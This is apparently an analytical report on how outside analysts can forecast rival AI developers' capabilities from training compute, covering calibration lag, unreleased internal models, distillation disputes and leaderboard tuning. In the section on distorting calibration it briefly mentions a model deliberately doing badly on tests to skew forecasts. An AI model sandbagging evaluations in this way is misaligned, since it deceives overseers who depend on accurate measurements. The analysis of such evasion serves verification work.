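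On this account, OpenAI's capability has risen for different reasons at different times. For example, it could gain a steady 15 points a year, with 2 points coming from better pretraining and 13 from better use of tokens at first, and 10 from pretraining and 5 from tokens later. The loss curve would bend sharply while the capability curve stayed straight. An analyst who saw the bend and added the extra 8 points from pretraining to the old rate would forecast 23 points a year instead of 15.

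The note presents this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation also requires one source of progress to slow at about the time the other sped up. That is plausible if a company moved staff and compute from RL back to pretraining, but it could equally be a coincidence that needs explaining. Running OpenAI's models from before and after the break with the same small limit on output tokens would be one test. If the explanation is right, their scores should show a break that the ordinary index does not.

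### What can an outsider fit?

The two-input curve is very hard to fit for a single rival because few developers report RL compute. Anthropic's compute ceiling for its 2026 models, for example, covers both stages together. It is also unclear what RL compute should include. If a large model grades the attempts or writes the training problems, some of its compute arguably belongs in the total. Epoch AI raises the same question about a large model that generates training text for a smaller one.

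Compute estimates based on hardware are also less reliable for RL than for pretraining. During RL, the model generates its attempts one token at a time, which typically leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. An analyst who knows the chip-hours and assumes the usual pretraining speed will therefore tend to overestimate RL compute in FLOP.

Better reporting would not solve the whole problem, because developers tend to increase both kinds of compute together. If a later model has more pretraining and more RL than an earlier one, the analyst can't easily tell which of them improved the score. In a simple fit that is linear in the logarithms of both, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the standard error of each slope by

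1 / √(1 − ρ²)

That is a factor of 2.3 when ρ is 0.9. Three or four models are barely enough to fit a line with one slope, and the S-shaped curve has five unknowns.

The cleanest evidence would come from testing a developer's pretrained model alongside the finished one, since the difference between them shows what post-training added. Closed developers rarely release the pretrained model, but open-weight developers sometimes do. Ivanov used such releases in November 2026 to estimate how fast models improve when pretraining loss stays fixed.

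The study includes 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. These were all the reasoning models that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the study's hardware. For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's log-perplexity on text from after every model's training cutoff, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

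ECI = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The estimate of c, the yearly gain at constant loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at constant loss improved 52% as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75%. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

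At a slope of 15, a gain of 6.9 points a year equals the gain from multiplying training compute by 2.9. An analyst who tracked only an open-weight rival's pretraining would miss about that much progress each year. The figure doesn't isolate the return on RL compute, because it includes anything else that makes a finished model better without improving its base model's predictions, such as imitating a stronger model or thinking for longer. It also leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, such as from GPT-4o to o3, because all 19 models could already reason.

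If a rival releases its base models, an analyst can use Ivanov's equation without estimating pretraining compute, which is uncertain. The equation uses perplexity instead, and measuring that requires only the weights and some fresh text. But the analyst can measure perplexity only after the base model exists, so forecasting a declared run still requires a relation between compute and loss. The equation is harder to apply to closed developers, because outsiders usually can't get the base model's token probabilities.

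Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% applies to closed frontier models, particularly if an agreement capped perplexity and left post-training as the main way to improve. Developers would then put much more effort into RL than they did during the study's 18 months. The result also changed more when Ivanov looked at models from a single developer, although it stayed within the error ranges. For one rival, an analyst could use 6.9 points a year as a starting estimate of the gains that pretraining doesn't explain, but should allow for a considerably wider range than for the field.

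## How far do released models trail what the developer has?

An outside analyst can plot a model's capability against its training compute only after the developer releases it, testers score it, and somebody estimates how much compute it took to train. By then, the developer has usually built a better one. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was about three months of progress ahead of its best public one. But the newest Claude model with a public compute estimate was 21 months old, so missing compute estimates delayed outside analysts far more than unreleased models did.

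### Three delays

Between pretraining and release, a developer carries out RL post-training, runs safety tests and prepares to serve customers, which can take months. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not give outside developers access until 16 April 2025. Outsiders sometimes hear of a model before they can use it. In August 2026, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), an Anthropic risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that outperformed the company's top public model. Analysts got no data point from the disclosure because nobody outside Anthropic could test Model 2.

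Scores can arrive quickly if the developer cooperates. For example, Epoch AI's table has entries for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores for other models take longer. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, has a row in the table but no index score.

The scores are also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were getting harder to measure. One reason is that strong models get close to full marks. The capability index relates capability to benchmark scores with a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, one more unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% to only 98%. A few broken questions can hide an improvement that small.

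A usable compute figure takes longest to become available, and for a closed model it may never be available. For each of five developers, the table below compares the newest model that has a compute figure with the newest flagship, using Epoch AI's data up to mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Newest model with a compute figure | ECI | Newest flagship | ECI | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
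| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.7 | 143.8 | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 0 | 0 |

The three Chinese developers publish their weights, and their compute figures are more recent. But their models score well below the American flagships, so the best-documented points on the plot tend to be the least informative about the frontier. OpenAI's releases show the same trade-off. Epoch AI is confident of its compute figure for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which came out two days before GPT-5, but the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The open-weight model scores 140.6, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini from six months earlier and 9.4 points below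 GPT-5.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

The charts Kaplan published in December 2026 end with three models that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 gives their AECI scores and pretraining losses.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
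| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November internal model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the best public model. Kaplan confirms that the internal model is the strongest in use inside the company. METR estimates Anthropic's recent pace at 29 points a year, which makes the 6.9-point gap just under three months of progress. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 15 points a year, the gap would be five and a half months.

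The dates give a second estimate of the lag. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The internal models had passed Fable 5.2's score of 179.4 between August and September, so the public got that level of capability about two months after Anthropic's staff did.

Loss suggests a longer lead. The loss of Anthropic's public models fell by 0.013 in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The November internal model's loss is another 0.012 lower, which would take almost five months at that rate. This estimate is rough because a developer's loss falls in steps, not at a steady rate. The internal model's post-training may not yet have turned all of the improvement in loss into points.

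The gap also varies from week to week, growing while the developer trains new models and shrinking on the day it releases one. If the November internal model was ready before 9 November, Anthropic's best internal model led its public models by 8.9 points the day before the release and by 6.9 points the next day.

Points on the AECI seem to be smaller than points on the public index, the ECI. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the AECI rose by 29.4 points and the ECI by 19.2. If the same ratio holds higher up the scale, the 6.9-point gap on the AECI is about 4.5 points on the ECI, which is the index an outsider would use.

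These charts also show how much of the lag comes from keeping models unreleased and how much comes from missing compute figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last Claude model with a compute estimate, scores 140.5 on the AECI, 45.8 points below the November internal model. Fable 5.2, which is public, scores 38.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covering 85% of that gap. An agreement requiring Anthropic to report the training compute of its public models would therefore close most of its calibration lag without revealing anything about its unreleased ones.

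### What METR saw

METR had placed some of Anthropic's internal models on the index a month earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on compute, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

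METR's report lists four models that Anthropic never released in that form, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article. One dates from 2022. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, then the best public Claude model. That 4.1-point gap is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. METR found overly hard or broken questions in three of Model 4's fifteen benchmarks, and excluding those benchmarks raised its score by 1.1 points.

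METR's scores and Anthropic's December charts use different versions of the scale. Opus 5.5 scores 174.5 in METR's data and 177.4 in the charts, so scores are comparable only within one source. Model 4 beats Opus 5.5 by 4.1 points in METR's data, and the September internal model beats it by 4.4 in the charts. The two may well be the same model, in which case it is more than 2 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the public model. Comparing Model 4's 178.6 from METR directly with Fable 5.2's 179.4 from the charts would instead suggest that the public model was better.

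Some internal models are only slightly better than public ones. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models, and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. The internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. A list of unreleased models can make a developer's lead look larger than it is, because some entries are early versions of released products.

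Including internal models also changes the estimated trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change in pace. METR fitted both a single jump and a lasting speed-up to data up to Mythos 5, then used each fit to predict Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4. According to 新智元, the lasting speed-up forecasts missed by 1.9 points and the single-jump forecasts by 3.9. The lasting speed-up did better in 81% of statistical resamples. Only one of the four test models was public, so an outsider could hardly have run the same test.

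The data Anthropic shared for METR's assessment would be almost ideal for fitting a compute-to-capability curve. According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, it included training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Most of this is missing from the public version. METR was allowed to say where Anthropic had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full data would leave room for disagreement.

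An independent judgement of a developer's models can take months, even when the developer cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and assesses Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's August report, agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

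Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can test strong internal models before release. This could remove most of the lag for the evaluators and for anyone who trusts their published scores. A rival government's analysts are unlikely to get such access.

### OpenAI's next model, and models that never come out

OpenAI has disclosed less about capability. The loss series that Pachocki published in November 2026 ends with an unreleased model at 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best public model. The gap of 0.029 is about two months of progress at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026, 0.156 a year. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, it would be 16 months. The two-month estimate therefore depends on the 2026 pace continuing.

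Raschka describes the dates in the series as release or evaluation dates, so the unreleased model's date is probably the day OpenAI tested it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long before that it finished training or how long it will take to reach customers. The loss also describes only the base model. Anthropic's charts have no AECI score for the unreleased model, so the gap in points can only be guessed. A similar fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came with 10 more AECI points, but neither model had reasoning training, and the relation may differ for models that have had it.

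Some models are never released, so they never become calibration points. The oldest of the four models on METR's list, for example, dates from 2022, and Anthropic still hasn't released it. A developer can apply what it learned from training such a model to its next release. An analyst who sees only the releases may then attribute two generations of progress to one, and could mistake the result for a jump.

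A missing model can also bias the developer offset, in a direction that depends on why the model is missing. If a developer shelves disappointing runs, its released models make its typical run look better than it is. If the models it withholds because of safety test results are mostly its most capable ones, the released models make its typical run look worse than it is.

### The gap between countries is a different measure

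On Epoch AI's figures, the best open-weight model in mid-June 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. It scored 152.7, which was 8.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest-scoring public model. The first closed model to score higher than GLM-5.2 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.4 in November 2025, so open-weight models were about seven months behind.

The Chinese gap was slightly smaller because Alibaba keeps the weights of its best model, Qwen3.7-Max, private. That model scored 153.2 in May 2026, six months after Gemini 3 Pro. Both gaps are uncertain by several months. GLM-5.2's score has an interval from 149.0 to 159.7, and closed models reached the lower end in 2025 and the upper end in spring 2026.

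These gaps compare one developer's public models with another's. Calibration lag compares a developer's calibration points with the best model it has built. Either can be large while the other is small. A Chinese company that publishes every model, with its compute, a week after training ends might be seven months behind the American frontier, but its curve would be up to date. An American company could have the best public model and an unreleased one that is six months ahead of it.

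If an analyst assumes that efficiency grows sixfold a year, mistaking the seven-month national gap for the Chinese company's calibration lag would add an unwarranted correction of almost 7 points to the company's line. The national gap is also a poor measure of how far Chinese models trail the best American model in existence. To estimate that, an analyst would have to add the lead American developers have over their own public models, perhaps two or three months, and subtract any lead Chinese developers have over theirs.

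### Turning a lag into an error

While the analyst waits for a new calibration point, the developer's methods improve. If its compute efficiency grows g-fold a year, a lag of m months hides a factor of

hidden efficiency = g^(m/12)

and the analyst's line is too low by

error = β × (m/12) × log₁₀ g

points, where β is the slope. The table uses a slope of 15 and the published threefold and sixfold rates. It includes 21 months because that is how old Anthropic's last calibration point is.

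| Lag | Hidden factor at threefold a year | Points | Hidden factor at sixfold a year | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 12 months | 3 | 7.2 | 6 | 11.7 |
| 21 months | 6.8 | 12.5 | 23 | 20.4 |

A four-month lag adds less error than the ordinary variation between one developer's models. A year's lag is more serious, particularly when estimating compute from a score. If the error grows sixfold with each year of lag, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to have used 3 × 10²⁶, well over a limit of 10²⁶.

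The formula covers efficiency alone, which is enough when the developer has declared the compute of the run in question. To estimate the best model a developer has now, the analyst also needs to know how much larger its runs have become:

hidden points = β × ((m/12) × log₁₀ g + log₁₀ k)

where k is the ratio of the unseen model's compute to that of the last calibration point. With a 12-month lag, sixfold efficiency growth and runs three times as large, the developer's best model would be about 19 points above the last calibration point.

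An analyst should add the expected rise to the old line, but the lag multiplies the uncertainty in g. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the yearly gain runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. With that interval, the correction could be 1.5 to 8.5 points over four months and 8 to 45 points over 21 months. The second range is so wide that the correction is little better than none. One recent compute figure would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the field's rate of progress.

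The analyst also has to measure m between the dates the two models are finished. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, then declares a new run that will finish in December. The methods behind the two models are 11 months apart, but counting from the release date gives eight. At sixfold a year, the missing three months amount to 2.9 points. Release dates work well enough for forecasting one release from another if the wait before release stays about the same, because the error then cancels.

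The lag between a developer's released and internal models can shrink as well as grow. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic keeps releasing the models it already has, its public models will catch up somewhat with its internal ones.

### When the largest models stay inside

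A developer may keep its largest model for training others and sell the smaller, cheaper ones that result, because a very large model is expensive to serve. The released models then mislead an analyst in two directions at once.

Suppose that a developer's models, when it trains them without help from a stronger one, follow the line

S = 100 + 15(log₁₀ C − 24)

Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which scores 130, and doesn't release it. It then trains a small model with 10²⁵ FLOP on the large one's outputs. On its own the small model would have scored 115, but with this training it scores 122, and the developer releases it. An analyst who sees only the small model will put the developer's best score at 122, which is 8 points too low, and will place the developer 7 points above its true line. If the developer then declares another run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the analyst will forecast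 a score of 137, but the new model will score only 130 because there is no stronger model for it to learn from.

Counting the large model's compute toward the small model doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can reuse the large model to train many small ones. With that compute included, the small model would appear to have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and to lie more than 8 points below the line.

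The error also changes over time. Each better teacher makes the next small model more capable at the same training compute, which looks like a rapid gain in efficiency on a plot of released models. dprkay found a possible case of this in Anthropic's data. Opus models have been improving by 34.8 points a year and the larger Mythos models by 27 to 29. If both rates continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones, so at least one rate will probably have to change. dprkay suggests that the Opus models have been catching up by learning from Mythos, but thinks this is only part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos trend.

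Anthropic is only a partial example because it also sells its larger models. Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. An analyst can fit separate trends to the larger and smaller Claude models and see whether the smaller ones have improved faster. For a developer that releases only small models, the best available check is to compare the models from before and after the developer probably had a large teacher model. A sudden rise in the small models' scores, with no increase in their compute, could be the first public sign of an unreleased large model.

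## Can a rival distort the models that outsiders calibrate on?

Developers keep models private for ordinary commercial reasons, but one that knows a rival is fitting a curve to its releases may also withhold models to distort that curve. It can also misreport how much compute its released models took, or train them to do well on the tests. The direction in which it would want to push the curve depends on what it has to hide. A low offset makes its declared runs look harmless, because the analyst then forecasts low scores. A high offset is more useful to a developer that has secretly trained a model above an agreed compute limit, because the analyst then infers less compute from the model's score.

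### Hidden models and false compute figures

A rival can lower its fitted offset by withholding its most efficient models. Developer R's three releases beat the field's line by 6, 5 and 7 points, which gave a pooled offset of 4.5. Suppose R had also trained, but not released, a fourth model that beat the line by 12. Including it would raise the average gap to 7.5 points and the pooled offset to 6, so hiding it lowers the forecast for a typical run by only 1.5 points. But if R uses the hidden model's methods for its next run, that run could also beat the line by 12, and the forecast would be 7.5 points too low.

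One possible sign of distortion is a data centre far larger than the developer's released models can account for, although experiments and customers also use a lot of chips. A sudden jump in the developer's scores is clearer evidence, but it comes too late to improve the forecast.

Overstating the compute of released models also lowers the offset, and understating it raises the offset. A threefold misstatement shifts the line by 7.2 points at a slope of 15, just as an analyst's honest error of the same size would. If a developer understates its compute threefold, a secret model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP appears to have used only 3.3 × 10²⁵.

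A developer would probably find it easier to understate its training compute than to overstate it. It can't plausibly claim more operations than its chips could have performed, but it can always say that the unreported capacity went to experiments. Even with open weights, a developer that trained on 36 trillion tokens could report 12 trillion, and nothing in the files would directly contradict it. Records of chips, electricity and running time would be a better check.

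A model that deliberately does badly on tests also lowers the offset. One possible sign of this is that users get better work from the model than its scores predict.

### Tuning for the leaderboard

Tuning a model to public benchmarks raises its offset on those benchmarks. This overlaps with ordinary task-specific training, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart. The best-known dispute involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which took second place. Meta released a different version to the public, and that one ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its own policies to prevent a repeat.

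*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers could test many variants privately, publish the best score and retract the others. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The best score tends to be too high even if the variants are all equally good, because the winner usually got lucky. The best of 27 independent noisy scores is on average about two standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation were 2 points on a capability index, the winner would gain about 4 points, equivalent to 1.8 times the compute.

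Developers with more of the leaderboard's data also had an advantage. The paper estimates that even limited extra data could raise results on ArenaHard, a test set with similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms.

A composite index is harder to inflate than a single benchmark score, because tuning for one benchmark leaves the others unchanged. But the list of benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is public, and testers run each model on only some of them, so one inflated score can still affect a model's ECI score.

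### Capability that another developer paid for

Distillation raises the offset even when the developer publishes no false figures. The student model reaches a capability without the compute that first produced it, so part of its developer's apparent efficiency comes from compute the teacher's developer used. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told US senators in April 2026 that distillation can't copy a model wholesale, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own training (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

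Distillation adds little to a student model's total training compute, even if an analyst also counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of a version of its much larger R1. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training the student took 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and generating the outputs took 8.2 × 10²⁰. That estimate assumes 800,000 samples of about 750 tokens and counts all of R1's 685 billion parameters. But R1 uses only 37 billion parameters on each token, and Epoch AI puts the samples for the original R1 distillation at about 5,000 tokens each. With those figures, training the student took 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and generating the outputs took 3.0 × 10²⁰. Training R1 itself took about 8,000 times as much as both steps together.

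A simple model shows why the resulting offset may not apply to a larger run. Suppose that a teacher closes a fraction d of the gap between its own score, T, and the score the student would have reached alone:

S = S_alone + d × (T − S_alone)

This applies while T is higher than S_alone. Suppose the developer would score 115 alone at 10²⁵ FLOP and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The teacher scores 145, and d is 0.4. An analyst calibrates on the 10²⁵ FLOP model and uses the correct slope.

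| Training compute (FLOP) | Score alone | Score with the teacher | Analyst's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 115 | 127 | – | – |
| 10²⁶ | 130 | 136 | 142 | 6 too high |
| 10²⁷ | 145 | 145 | 157 | 12 too high |

The 12-point advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP disappears by the time the developer reaches the teacher's level, although it looks like a sixfold gain in efficiency. Mistaking it for one also makes large runs look smaller than they are. A 10²⁷ FLOP model that scores 145 would appear to have used 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

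If the teacher had also improved by 15 points for each tenfold increase in the student's compute, the forecasts would have been right. An analyst could therefore predict a distilling developer quite well for years, until the teachers stopped improving or the developer lost access to them. Forecasts for Chinese companies could fail in this way if American companies agreed to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which a fitted offset combines, and ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

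The model is too simple in at least one respect. Developers also train with reinforcement learning on their own tasks, so a student can pass its teacher in some areas before its general score catches up.

### How much does distillation help?

The measured gains from training on a rival's outputs range from very large to almost none. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B solved 0.8% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems before any extra training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52 and 55% after training on worked solutions from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 12.1 and 16.3% after training on the worked solutions. The near-zero starting score on GSM8K suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format, so part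 of the GSM8K gain may come from learning that format.

A student model that is already good gains less from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on 500 MATH problems before distillation and 67.8% afterwards. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, probably had little new to add. Training on the teacher's final answers without the reasoning reduced the score to 31.4%.

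A much stronger teacher isn't necessarily better either. In a pretraining experiment in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), the largest teacher improved an ordinary student by 2.6%, but smaller teachers improved it more. In the formula above, this would mean that d falls when the gap between teacher and student gets too wide.

These experiments used small student models and narrow tests, so they provide little evidence about a frontier developer's whole index score. Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a several-fold saving in compute remains the most useful figure. Epoch also found that the saving depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen models was equivalent to several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, but orders of magnitude more on MATH. A threefold saving would add about 7 points to the offset.

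### The accusations of 2026

American developers spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. By September, Anthropic had accused several more companies, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these counts for five of them.

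| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI used for MiniMax, Alibaba's total would be about 1.5 trillion tokens. The original R1 distillation needed about 4 billion, so Alibaba would have had enough even if only a small part was useful for training.

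The US government has also accused Chinese developers of distillation. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The administration linked this to Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3. In September, an advisory from US agencies named six Chinese companies, and at the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

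Most of the replies came from outside the accused companies. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too. Researchers who defended Kimi K3 pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report gives the Fable 5 allegation limited support, because the campaigns it describes mainly targeted the Opus models and it mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

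The counts all come from the accuser, but there is other evidence of distillation. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe the practice, including unauthorised distillation. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that distillation happens. She also told the senators that public information doesn't show how much distillation helps, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

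*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts Fable 5 at 163 on the ECI and Kimi K3 at 158, but acknowledges that benchmark data alone can't show how much of a Chinese model's capability comes from engineering and how much from distillation.

ByteDance offers a rough comparison because its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023, accepting that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for its size, as one would expect from a developer that doesn't distill rival models. But this is a guess about one company, and ByteDance differs from its competitors in many other ways.

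### What can an analyst check?

Private or newly written tests are the best protection against tuning. The analyst compares the rival's drop from public to private tests with the drop for other developers. If the rival falls from 150 to 144 and the others fall by 1 point on average, about 5 points of the rival's offset probably come from tuning. The comparison also works when test answers reached the model indirectly, for example through a teacher model that trained on them. In that case, a search of the student's training text might find no copied questions.

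*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its users write their own questions. The paper also points out that private evaluators hide some or all of their procedure, so outsiders have to trust them. When an evaluator tests a closed model, the questions go to the developer's servers, so they may not stay private for long.

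Private tests could also help with a dispute about distilled models. A White House memo in April 2026 argued that these models match the originals only "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If the memo is right, distilled models' scores should drop more than other models' scores on new tests.

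Using several evaluators protects against a developer that publishes only flattering results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12. The ECI also ranks K3 behind Fable 5, so at least that ranking doesn't depend on Moonshot's choice of tests. But evaluators who all use the same public benchmarks will share the same error.

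Comparing sizes within a family can expose a false compute figure for one model, because that model will fall off the trend set by the others. It might also reveal distillation. In the example above, students of different sizes with the same teacher gain only 9 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15. But a slope fitted to three or four models is so uncertain that an analyst could easily miss the difference.

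An analyst should also run open weights and compare the results with the developer's hosted service. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anyone who tested Kimi through that service might have been measuring Claude, which would raise Moonshot's estimated offset. DeepSeek allegedly did the same for selected users of certain coding tools, so a comparison using only simple questions could have missed it. Running the weights avoids this problem, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of hardware. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model because they don't have its weights.

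None of these checks can find a model that the developer never releases or mentions. They also miss compute figures that are wrong by the same factor for every model, since such errors change only the height of the line. A distilled model can pass every check, since it really has the capability that the tests measure.

Finding the teacher requires other evidence. One method compares the words and phrases that a model uses unusually often with those that other models favor. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. *How to catch a distilled model* proposes planting a hidden signature in the teacher's most active neurons, which would require help from the teacher's developer.

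Neither method shows how many points the teacher added, so an analyst who suspects distillation should make more than one forecast. For the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example, the forecast is 142 if the teachers keep improving, 136 if the old teacher is still the best available, and 130 if the developer has to train without a teacher.

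## How far can the curve be extrapolated, and how wide is the forecast?

Developer R's three released models were trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. If R declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, the analyst has to extend the curve one order of magnitude beyond the largest released model. Developers have successfully predicted their own models' performance across much larger gaps in compute, but outsiders have a shorter and more mixed record.

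### Developers forecasting their own models

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, measured their loss on its own code, and fitted

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value.

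OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. Most of them were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works for problems the small models sometimes solve, so it can't predict a skill they lack completely.

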